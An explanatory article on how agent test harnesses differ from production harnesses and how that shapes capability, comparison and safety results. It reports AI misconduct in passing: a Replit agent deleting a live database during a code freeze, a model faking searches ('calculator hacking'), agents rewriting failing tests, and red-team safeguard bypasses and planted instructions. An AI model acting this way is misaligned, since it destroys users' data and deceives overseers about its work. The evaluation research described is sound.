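# Designing test harnesses for deployed AI agents: how closely tests must match production use

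## What an agent's harness is and what a bare-model test leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it act. On its own, a model takes in text and produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as running commands and opening files, then returns the results to the model and repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses, both aimed mainly at programming. Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

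People who use an agent interact with the model and the harness together. Testers often leave out the harness, because the simplest way to examine a model is to send it prompts directly through its programming interface (API). How much testers can learn about the deployed agent from such a bare-model test depends on what the harness contributes.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents doing office work, represents the system under test as S = (M, H, E). M is the model, the trained component that maps context to text and, where the setup allows, to requests for action. H is the harness, which determines the actions available, the information returned to the model and the rules for carrying out requests. E is the environment, which the agent acts on, such as websites, databases or other people's systems. For a coding agent, this is the project's files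 and the machine that holds them.

The model (M) and the harness (H) are not fully separate. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes the model's weights from the harness but notes that developers train models with particular harnesses. A model may presumably work less well in an unfamiliar one.

Many authors call the same layer a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes the two words as near-synonyms in practice, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives them as alternatives. However, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" for the control loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory added to it. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because a running harness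 keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. The wider sense of "harness", which covers both, suits testing better because a missing memory file can change a result whether it belongs to the harness or the scaffold.

An evaluation harness is the program that hands out tasks, records the runs and scores them. It wraps an agent, whereas an agent harness wraps a model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) adds that the agent harness works during the task, while the evaluation harness measures the result after the task ends.

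### The agent loop

Agents built on language models run in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version in Codex, and Claude Code follows the same order:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its own instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
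3. The harness checks the tool call against its rules and then executes it or refuses.
4. The harness adds the output, or the refusal, to the prompt and calls the model again.

The loop stops when the model returns text without a tool call, or when the run reaches a limit the harness enforces. In the notation of Bisconti and colleagues, the harness builds an observation o_t from the environment's state s_t, the model requests an action a_t, and if the harness permits the action, the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}. A bare-model test has no a_t, and nothing outside the conversation changes.

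Codex resends the conversation with every call, so at the fortieth step the model's only information about the first thirty-nine is what the harness has kept in the prompt.

### One repair, with and without the harness

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces an example request through the loop that powers Claude Code. A programmer whose login code is broken asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts.

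In a single API call, the model cannot open auth.ts, so it can only answer in text. It might ask for the code or list common causes of login bugs. If the tester pastes the relevant files into the prompt, the model may well write a correct patch, but the call doesn't apply the patch or run the tests. A grader has to judge the patch by reading it or apply it separately. If the first attempt contains a small mistake, the model can't correct it because it never receives the error message that would have exposed it.

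In the product, the model receives a good deal of text before the programmer's one-line request. Claude Code starts with a system prompt that covers how to use tools, behave safely and format answers. It adds definitions of the tools for reading, editing, searching and running commands. It also loads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the project's owners write, and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of a memory file, which holds notes the model wrote in earlier sessions. Codex adds a description of its sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, and rules on when to ask the user for permission. If CLAUDE.md forbids editing the project's tests, the model receives that rule in the product but not in the bare-model test.

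On the first turn, the model requests a shell command that runs the test suite. The harness determines whether the command runs. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user before most shell commands and file edits. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model acts as a monitor, reviewing most actions in the user's place and blocking risky ones. Users can also install hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the loop and can block a tool call.

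All of these are safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors, approval steps and other protections around a model or product. A simple example is the prompt that asks the programmer to approve a shell command. When a safeguard blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. What the agent does next can matter a great deal for safety, but testers can't observe it if no calls are blocked during the test.

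In Anthropic's example, the command runs and three tests fail. On the second turn the model reads auth.ts and the test file. On the third it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which pass. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before each edit so the user can undo it. On the fourth turn the model reports the fix in a line of text. A cap of two tool-use turns would have ended the run before the edit, and the test would have recorded a failure for a model that could do the job. Such a cap is part of the agent's budget, which is the number of tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes text), turns or attempts, or the amount of time or money, that it may use.

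Four turns fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. A job with hundreds of tool calls may not fit, and then the harness performs compaction, replacing the older part of the record with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear during compaction. CLAUDE.md survives because the harness supplies it again with every request. So a user who typed "leave the payment code alone" at the start of a long session may have less protection by the end than a user who wrote the same words in CLAUDE.md. Single-prompt tests don't trigger compaction, and neither do most short agent tests.

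### How much of the product a test keeps

A bare-model test reduces the product to one prompt and one answer. A research harness, which evaluators or developers build for testing, restores the agent's loop and some of its tools, but it is usually simpler than the product and often lacks the product's safeguards. A test in the production harness runs the same system that users run, in a stated version and configuration.

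| | Bare-model test | Generic research harness | Production harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions ahead of the request | Whatever the tester writes | Usually a short general prompt | System prompt, project files, saved memory |
| Tools | None | A few, such as a shell or file tools | The product's own set, plus any the user connects |
| Check before an action | No actions to check | Often none | Permission rules, approval prompts or a classifier |
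| Long runs | One answer, then the end | May lack compaction | Automatic compaction |
| Evidence for the grader | Text | Text, tool calls and changed files | The same, plus the agent's response to safeguards |

Research harnesses vary a lot. The one in mini-SWE-agent, a research coding agent, is 100 lines of Python. The main harness in *Boiling the Frog* runs in a container with no network and offers three tools, for listing a directory, reading a file and writing a file. An agent given the login repair in that harness could edit auth.ts but could not run the tests, so it would finish without knowing whether the fix worked. Bisconti and colleagues kept the harness small to isolate one basic failure, in which an agent reads a document and writes an unsafe change into it. They accept that realistic deployment tests need richer harnesses, and they also ran transfer tests through Claude Code,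 Codex and two others.

A test that runs the actual product can still omit much of what an ordinary user's session contains. Claude Code, for example, has a "bare mode" that starts without project instructions, automatic memory, hooks or connected external tools. Anthropic recommends it for scripted runs that need the same result on every machine. Testers may reasonably want that consistency, but bare mode keeps the product's loop without much of the context and tooling that users normally have.

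How much any of this matters depends on what the test measures. A capability is what a system can do when the setup draws out its best performance. For example, the agent can repair auth.ts if it has a shell and enough turns. A propensity is how often a system does something under given conditions, such as the share of runs in which the agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes and leaves the bug in place. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that evaluation has mostly concentrated on capabilities. But a system can have a skill and little propensity to use it in a particular way. A system with strong communication skills, for instance, is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks if it has little tendency to manipulate.

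Safety tests have the reverse problem, because a lack of skill can look like good conduct. Bisconti and colleagues separate capability failures, in which the agent cannot operate the environment (it calls the wrong tool, or writes invalid content), from safety failures, in which it can and uses that ability to create a risky state. For example, an agent that never manages to open a file will not break any rules about handling files. A low rate of unsafe outcomes is therefore hard to interpret unless the same agent, in the same harness, also completes ordinary tasks.

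### Why chat-style tests stopped being enough

Testers began with single prompts because people used the models that way. A chatbot's user typed a question and read the answer, so a test that sent one prompt and scored the answer was close to production use. Benchmarks for toxic language, social bias, common falsehoods and compliance with harmful requests all took this form.

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), models now work over many steps, using tools, keeping track of information and acting within a larger workflow. Their performance therefore depends on the setup around the model and on the environment as well as on the model itself. Anthropic notes in its guide to evaluations that mistakes also carry over from one turn to the next. A test that ends after one answer can't measure this effect.

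Once a model can act, its text is no longer a reliable guide to what happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation. Bisconti and colleagues apply the same point to harm. A model can write a reassuring message while it weakens an approval rule, or write something alarming and change nothing. They cite reports that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while code changes were supposed to be on hold, affecting the records of over 1,200 executives and companies. A test that scores only answers can't detect this kind of damage because it doesn't include a database the model could delete.

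A reduced interface can hide both an agent's abilities and its dangers. According to OpenAI, a model may finish a multi-step task in a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions, even if it never completes the task in a simpler one. Dangers can also go unseen, because an agent without write access cannot damage files, and one without a browser never encounters hostile instructions planted in a web page.

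A test can also show a danger that the product would prevent, because an approval prompt or a classifier would have stopped the destructive command that ran in the test. Gertler and colleagues cite one evaluation in which, by OpenAI's account, the measured propensity to compromise out-of-scope systems can fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt. A research harness with an unrestricted shell and no compaction may both understate how long an agent can keep working and overstate how often a destructive command would get through on a user's machine.

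## Deciding what the test must show and choosing the harness to match

Testers should write down the claim a test has to support before they choose a harness. One sentence is enough, such as "this agent can break into a poorly defended network" or "this agent rarely deletes files its user never mentioned". A harness that suits one of these claims can make the result worthless for the other. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces draft guidance that also starts with defining the objectives, then covers running and reporting tests.

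If a test report doesn't state what its score is meant to show, readers will decide for themselves. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe people reading the same benchmark score as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a guide to which agent to deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, because the model and the harness produced the score together. Even that reading holds only if the deployed agent uses the harness it was tested with.

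### The three claims in OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators names three kinds of claim and assigns a harness to each.

The first is that a system can do something under strong elicitation, which means drawing out a capability or behaviour that a simpler test would miss. To test this, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. This setup may be more powerful than the product, since skilled users can build their own harnesses. Budget also matters. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit in its simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the system can do.

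To support a claim that one system outperforms another, testers need a controlled comparison, with the same tasks, scoring and budget for both systems. They use either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. The shared harness doesn't have to resemble anything that users run. OpenAI gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, which reuses a few harnesses across models. When METR changed its test infrastructure, it re-evaluated models under the new setup.

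A harness for testing safeguards needs to match the attacker's methods and resources. AISI's testers used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5, which inserted a reusable pattern for bypassing the safeguards and preserved it from turn to turn. A test using only simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about the safeguards. But OpenAI also warns that testers can overstate the danger by giving the attacker an unrealistic budget.

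A fourth kind of claim is about how the agent behaves in use. In a footnote, the playbook leaves open how outside evaluators should test misalignment or propensity. OpenAI says this is difficult because a harness that supports longer work may also change which unintended behaviours appear. Yet claims about behaviour may well matter most to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their files.

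### Why behaviour in use depends most on matching production

How closely the harness must match production depends on which of the four claims the test is meant to support. Let p(M, H, E) be the chance that model M, in harness H and environment E, shows the behavior being tested. A capability claim is about the highest value of p across all the harnesses a capable user could build. The value of p in any one of those harnesses is a lower bound on that maximum, so a success is evidence of capability even if no product uses that harness.

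A comparison of two models measures the difference between p(M₁, H, E) and p(M₂, H, E), so an unrealistic harness matters little if it helps or hurts both models equally. One successful attack disproves a claim that safeguards always hold, whatever harness the attacker used, as long as the attack was on the real safeguards.

Behaviour in use is an average:

r = Σ w_h · p(M, h, E_h)

Here w_h is the share of real use that happens in harness h, and E_h is the mix of situations users bring to it. A harness that nobody uses has a weight of zero. The rate measured there could be higher or lower than r, and testers can't tell which from the result alone.

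The best evidence on this point comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared them with the rates after release.

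Their least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations, so the remaining gap had to come from differences between the test environment and the real one. Those differences were the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. A bare-model test would have found no calculator hacking, because the model would have had no browser tool to misuse.

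For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But its forecasts were not clearly better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. So sampling real use does not guarantee a good forecast, especially when little has changed between models.

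Training a model does not remove the need to match the test harness to production use. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model trained to behave well in one harness may still misbehave in another.

A "propensity" result can also be narrower than the word suggests. In *PropensityBench* (2025), an agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job. The safe tool always returns errors, and messages pressure the agent to finish. The result shows how often the agent uses the harmful tool after the safe one fails. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, testers would also need to know how often safe tools fail this way, which the scenario doesn't measure.

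| Claim | Suitable harness | Relation to the product | Error after a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do X | Strongest credible setup, with a capable user's tools and budget | Equal it at least, and exceed it where users could | A thin harness hides a real ability |
| Comparison: A outperforms B | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance | May ignore it | Testers credit the model with the work of a better harness |
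| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand attack X | The product's real safeguards, facing the attacker's own harness and budget | Equal it in the safeguards, exceed it in the attack | A weak attack makes the safeguards look strong |
| Behaviour in use: the agent does X at rate r | Production harness, with settings and tasks sampled from real use | Equal it | The rate is too high or too low, and nobody knows which |

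### One coding agent, four questions

Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding agent, and the bank worries that the agent will find a database password in an old configuration file and use it to change live customer records. All the tests below run against a copy of the database, and the numbers are invented.

The bank might ask whether the agent is able to do this. Testers tell it to try, and give it an unrestricted shell, compaction, a large token budget and ten attempts. It succeeds in eight. They leave out approval prompts because the question is what the system can do when nothing stops it.

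The bank may also be choosing between two models and want to know which is better at this kind of intrusion. Testers put both in the same small research harness with the same modest budget. The newer model succeeds in three runs out of ten and the older one in one. These rates understate what either could do with more help, which is acceptable because the bank only wants the order. (Ten runs each is far too few to settle even that, so a real comparison would need many more.)

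A different worry is that an outsider could cause the intrusion, for instance by planting instructions in a code library that the agent reads. Testing for this requires the bank's own approval prompts, monitor and permission rules, in the versions the bank runs. The attack can be as elaborate as a determined criminal could make it, including software that rewrites the planted instructions after each failure. The attack succeeds in one attempt out of fifty.

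Finally, the bank may want to know how often the agent does this unasked during ordinary work. Testers run the production harness with the bank's usual settings, project files and connected tools, on requests like those the bank's programmers make. The requests don't mention the password, and the agent uses it in two of 40,000 sessions.

The same agent can produce all of these results. If the bank took the eight successes out of ten as a forecast of daily use, it would ban a tool that almost never misbehaves unprompted. It would be badly unprepared for the planted instructions if it took the two in 40,000 as proof that the agent lacked the skill.

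### The dispute over testing inside products

Some benchmark builders choose not to test inside products. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 agent tasks, ran 14 models in its own harness, using the same code for each. Product harnesses differ in their tools and in how they retry failed steps, so a score reflects the product's engineering as well as the model. They also change between releases, and Ye and colleagues say that nobody can reproduce a score once the harness updates. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, uses a minimal agent loop because developers optimise each model for a different harness, and an elaborate one would favour the models tuned for it.

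Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, want to make this general practice. Researchers would keep the prompts, memory, tool handling and environment the same whenever they compare models, but developers could still change them in products. They reject Claude Code and Codex as the shared harness because each was built around one company's models, so a competitor's score would partly measure how well its model works in software designed for another.

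In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) at the software company Tessl argue that real coding agents work within a larger system of issue trackers, automated reviewers, tests and human comments. They want benchmarks to score both the whole system and its parts, much as programmers use both integration tests and unit tests. They point to the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in another harness, ForgeCode. They propose that each entry state its model, harness version, environment and dataset, and include at least one run that changes something other than the model.

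Much of this comes from a difference in purpose. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between asking which model contributes more in a fixed harness and asking which product performs best. Gorinova and colleagues are mostly concerned with the second question, as a buyer has reason to be. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a developer choosing an agent cares about cost, time and the supervision it needs, none of which a model-only score shows. It cites a case in which the same model used 65 times as many input tokens in one harness as in another.

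The real disagreement is over whether a fixed harness isolates the model. Gorinova and colleagues cite research suggesting that an agent's effectiveness comes from the fit between model and harness. If so, the wind tunnel suits some wings better than others. Zhang and colleagues make the problem precise by splitting the variation in scores into three parts:

Var(B) = model + harness + interaction

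B is the benchmark score, and the interaction term measures how much more a harness helps some models than others. A harness can change the models' ranking only through this interaction, because adding the same number of points to every score, however many, leaves the order unchanged.

The evidence is mixed on whether changing the harness changes how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in the open-source OpenCode, and found the same order every time. But Zhang and colleagues report a case in which adding one search tool reversed the order of two models on a coding benchmark. Rankings are probably reliable across harnesses only when the gaps between scores are wide. Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons in a locked harness, as long as researchers claim the ranking only for that harness. As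 an alternative, they propose a factorial test that runs every model in several harnesses and counts the reversals.

Ye and colleagues checked whether their harness favoured some models over others. It rejected 3.3% of tool calls as malformed, and several models from other developers had fewer rejections than Anthropic's. This is some evidence that the tool format is fair, but it doesn't show that the harness lets each model perform at its best.

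Their argument from changing releases is partly right. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted 518 releases of Codex in 293 days. They also ran the same model in 35 successive releases of another coding agent, Qwen Code. The share of bugs fixed varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, though some of that variation is probably chance because they tested each release on only 50 tasks, twice each. Token use per task rose by more than 70%. A score for "Qwen Code" with no version number therefore means little. But the researchers could still install and run each old release, so a tester who records the version can often repeat the test. The objection is stronger when part of the product runs on the developer's servers, where outsiders can't keep it from changing.

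The neutral harness is least convincing for claims about safety in use. Claw-Eval includes 125 rules against forbidden actions, and breaking one reduces the task's score to zero. Ye and colleagues justify this penalty by arguing that an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action is not "partially deployable". But they measured violations in their own harness, without any product's approval prompts or monitors. The scores can therefore be used to rank models under shared conditions, but not to estimate how often those models would break the rules inside Claude Code.

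Safety testers need to know whether a model that passes a test will behave well in deployment. Zhu and colleagues reply to worries about realism by comparing evaluation to a written exam, since a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed on the job. That comparison only covers failure, so it doesn't show that a model that passes will behave well. Even for capability, the inference from failure is doubtful, because a model can fail in a thin harness and succeed in a better one.

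### One model in many deployments

A developer may offer the same model in a chat app, in a coding agent that asks for approval, in the same agent running unattended, and through an API on which customers build their own harnesses. Its staff may use the model in another form. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal versions can have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters than public ones. Internal versions may also reach training systems and the model's own weights. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Laws in California and New York now require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

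If staff run a model through a research harness with no monitor, that harness is the production harness for claims about internal use. Testing the public product instead would probably understate the internal risk.

Outsiders rarely see these internal setups, so they may have to imitate them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They built a harness to resemble a hypothetical internal version of Claude Code, inferring its tools and context handling from the requests the public version sends to Anthropic. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of task, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present. For the main results, they compared five sets of scenarios instead of testing every combination.

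Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. Two of the models often refused to help, and changing the purpose of the research showed that the purpose generally drove the refusals, which a single scenario could not have shown. The study still depends on a guess about what the internal system looks like, and they caution that a model might sabotage work only when confident it would not be caught.

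Which deployments to test depends on whether the claim concerns the worst case or the average. For the worst case, testers can concentrate on the deployment with the most access and the fewest safeguards. Delaney and colleagues similarly say that internal reporting can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk model. For the average, testers need to know how much each deployment is used.

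The failure rate in the most common deployment can differ greatly from the overall rate. If 95% of sessions ask for approval and go wrong once in 100,000, while 5% run unattended and go wrong once in 1,000, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 6 in 100,000. Testing only the sessions that ask for approval would give an estimate about a sixth of the true rate and miss the unattended sessions, which would cause 84% of the incidents.

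Testing the two settings separately and then weighting the results also takes fewer runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once, testers need roughly 3/p runs, which is 3,000 in the unattended setting and 300,000 in the other. Testing every combination of options soon takes too many runs, since three permission modes, four sets of tools and five models already make 60 combinations. A sensible compromise is to start with the default configuration, add the most permissive one in wide use and any internal one with special access, and then change one setting at a time.

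Testers also need to sample tasks within each deployment. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from real traffic, and their later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic may be the best guide. Their ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, API use, Codex and conversations with attached files, so its rates apply only to the remaining traffic. To cover internal use, they separately sampled about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees.

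Outside testers usually have no such records. When Williams and colleagues replaced the private traffic with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Estimates with that much error are still useful for chat, but they did not test whether a public substitute would work for agents. To estimate how a coding agent behaves, an outside tester will probably need the developer to supply at least the share of sessions in each configuration.

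Uniform sampling also misses rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. They suggest oversampling situations where trouble is more likely, then correcting for the bias. This is the same weighting, applied to tasks instead of deployments. This can fail when a new release gives the agent an ability that was unavailable to past users, because the old conversations may contain nothing that would lead the agent to use it.

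## Measuring how much the harness changes what a model can do

Most published agent scores come from a single harness, so readers can't tell how much a different one would have changed them. Studies that compare harnesses directly have found anything from no detectable difference to scores several times higher in one harness than in another. Some of this variation reflects real differences in how well harnesses suit particular models and tasks, and the rest comes from small samples and uneven comparisons.

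### Running a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, testers run the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses, with the same scoring and budget, and compare the outcomes task by task. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, environments, exact model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds the same. Each harness otherwise runs as released, so differences in prompts, tool formats, and rules for retrying and stopping are part of the comparison. Testers need to keep the exact model version fixed because a model can change while its name stays the same. AISI reports that it changed its estimate of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do because of a newer checkpoint.

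Only the tasks on which the harnesses disagree can separate them. Suppose that out of n tasks, harness A alone solves b and harness B alone solves c. The difference in success rate is (b − c)/n. If the harnesses were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be

p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + … + C(b+c, m)] / 2^(b+c)

where m is the smaller of b and c, C(b+c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the b+c disagreements, and p is capped at 1. Statisticians call this McNemar's exact test. A rough 95% interval for the difference is

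(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Two identical runs of an agent will produce different outcomes on some tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as their baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

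Thirteen percent of 45 tasks is about six. If the same harness did better on all six, the formula gives p = 2/64, or 0.03, and the measured gap of 13 points would have an interval from about 3 to 23. A five-to-one split gives p = 0.22, which is not evidence of a difference between the harnesses. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, and one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

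A single run can be misleading, even with 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that testers would have reported as a harness effect if they had done only that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

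Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so testers can't count three attempts at 50 tasks as 150 results. One solution is a clustered bootstrap. Testers draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all attempts at each drawn task together, recompute the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those gaps is the 95% confidence interval.

### Removing one component at a time

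Swapping whole harnesses can show that the harness matters, but not which part of it. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness with a fixed loop and separately varied its planning, tools and context handling. They tested four open models on two coding benchmarks, in 176 settings in total.

The researchers compared five strategies for managing context. The simplest did nothing, so a run ended when its record outgrew the context window. The most elaborate first replaced old tool output with short stubs, then summarised the oldest part of the record if it was still too long. Managing context helped most when the window was small, mainly because it kept runs from ending early. A written plan made weaker models more successful, but for stronger models it mostly saved money. Ready-made file and search tools helped models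 that used the shell poorly, while models that used it well did fine with the shell alone.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found that a package of harness changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the context window was 20,480 tokens. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the difference nearly disappeared. The package shortened old tool output, interrupted the agent when it repeated itself and corrected some predictable command errors, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the gain. Tasks from the same software project also resemble one another. When Lewis compared whole projects instead of tasks, the gain in solved tasks was no longer statistically significant, although the gain in partial repairs was significant.

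Removing components one at a time can understate their importance, because one component can stand in for another. Liu and Han took the file-editing tools out of Claude Code in one test and the shell in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5 finished within one task of its usual score. The agent may still need one or the other, since a model without editing tools can edit files through the shell. Testers who suspect this kind of substitution can check for it by removing both components together.

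### What else can produce a gap

Unequal resource use is the most obvious confound, and a shared token limit doesn't fully remove it. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, according to Liu and Han, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The same token limit therefore tends to allow fewer steps in Claude Code. If the limit is on steps instead, one harness can use more tokens per step than the other. Plotting success against tokens used avoids having to choose between the two limits.

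Testers may also connect one harness to the benchmark better than the other. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Internet access can matter as much. In Liu and Han's own early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. With access, a harness might have scored higher only because its web tool was better at finding the fixes.

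It is harder to decide how to treat a model that its developer trained in one of the harnesses. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. This training confounds a comparison of the harnesses' designs, but it also affects what the deployed product can do, so a test of the product that removed its effect would give the wrong result.

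### Where the harness or the budget mattered

The harness's effects are clearest on long tasks. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness used compaction. This fits the results from Fan and colleagues and from Lewis, since an attack with many steps produces a long record. Token budget also had a large effect. In AISI's ranges, a tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by up to 59% with no change to the model.

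Comparisons of whole harnesses have found more striking differences, some on thin evidence. In *SWE-Bench Mobile*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 feature requests from the iPhone app of the social media company Xiaohongshu. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of them in the commercial editor Cursor and 2% in the open-source OpenCode. Tian and colleagues describe this as a sixfold gap and conclude that agent design matters as much as the model.

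Cursor completed six of the 50 tasks (12%) and OpenCode completed one (2%). If Cursor's six included OpenCode's one, the results differed on five tasks, all in Cursor's favour, and p = 2/32, or 0.06. If not, they differed on seven tasks, six of them in Cursor's favour, and p = 0.125. Neither p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The separate 95% intervals are roughly 5% to 24% for Cursor and 0.05% to 11% for OpenCode. One more success in OpenCode would have halved the ratio, and when Tian and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 three times in Claude Code, its total varied by one task.

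The partial scores are better evidence of a real gap. Opus 4.5 passed 28.1% of the benchmark's 449 individual checks in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode, or about 126 against 54. Checks on the same task tend to pass or fail together, so this evidence is weaker than the number of checks suggests. Gertler and colleagues caution that the comparison did not match computing effort, but OpenCode cost $9.33 per task and Cursor $3.50, so higher spending can't explain Cursor's lead. The checks also covered only the text of the code changes, without compiling or running the app. Cursor's advantage didn't extend to every model either. GPT-5.1 completed three tasks in OpenCode, one in Cursor and none in Codex. Cursor probably did suit Opus 4.5 better, but the factor of six is unreliable.

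CORE-Bench is a more convincing example. It tests whether agents can reproduce results from published papers using the papers' code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models under common conditions, had tested models on it using a standard harness, CORE-Agent. After an outside researcher reported much better results with Claude Code, the team checked those results and published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

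| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |

Correcting grading errors then raised the Opus 4.5 score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, so only the earlier rise from 42% to 78% reflects the harness. Two failures remained at 95%, so the benchmark must have around 40 tasks. The harness therefore accounts for about 15 more solved tasks, which is well beyond the usual variation between reruns.

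The HAL team now doubts its earlier assumption that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness could serve every model. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The data are not enough to separate these explanations. Either would make a fixed harness less fair over time, because it would understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

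*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered far more combinations, running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit. For nine of the models, the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Some of that gap is chance, because each combination was run only once and random variation alone would separate the highest and lowest of seven scores. One weak harness, Nanobot, also widens the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores span 6.6 points across all seven harnesses but only 3.3 without Nanobot. Among the other six, its lowest score came in Codex, which its own developer makes, so a developer's harness isn't necessarily the best choice for its model.

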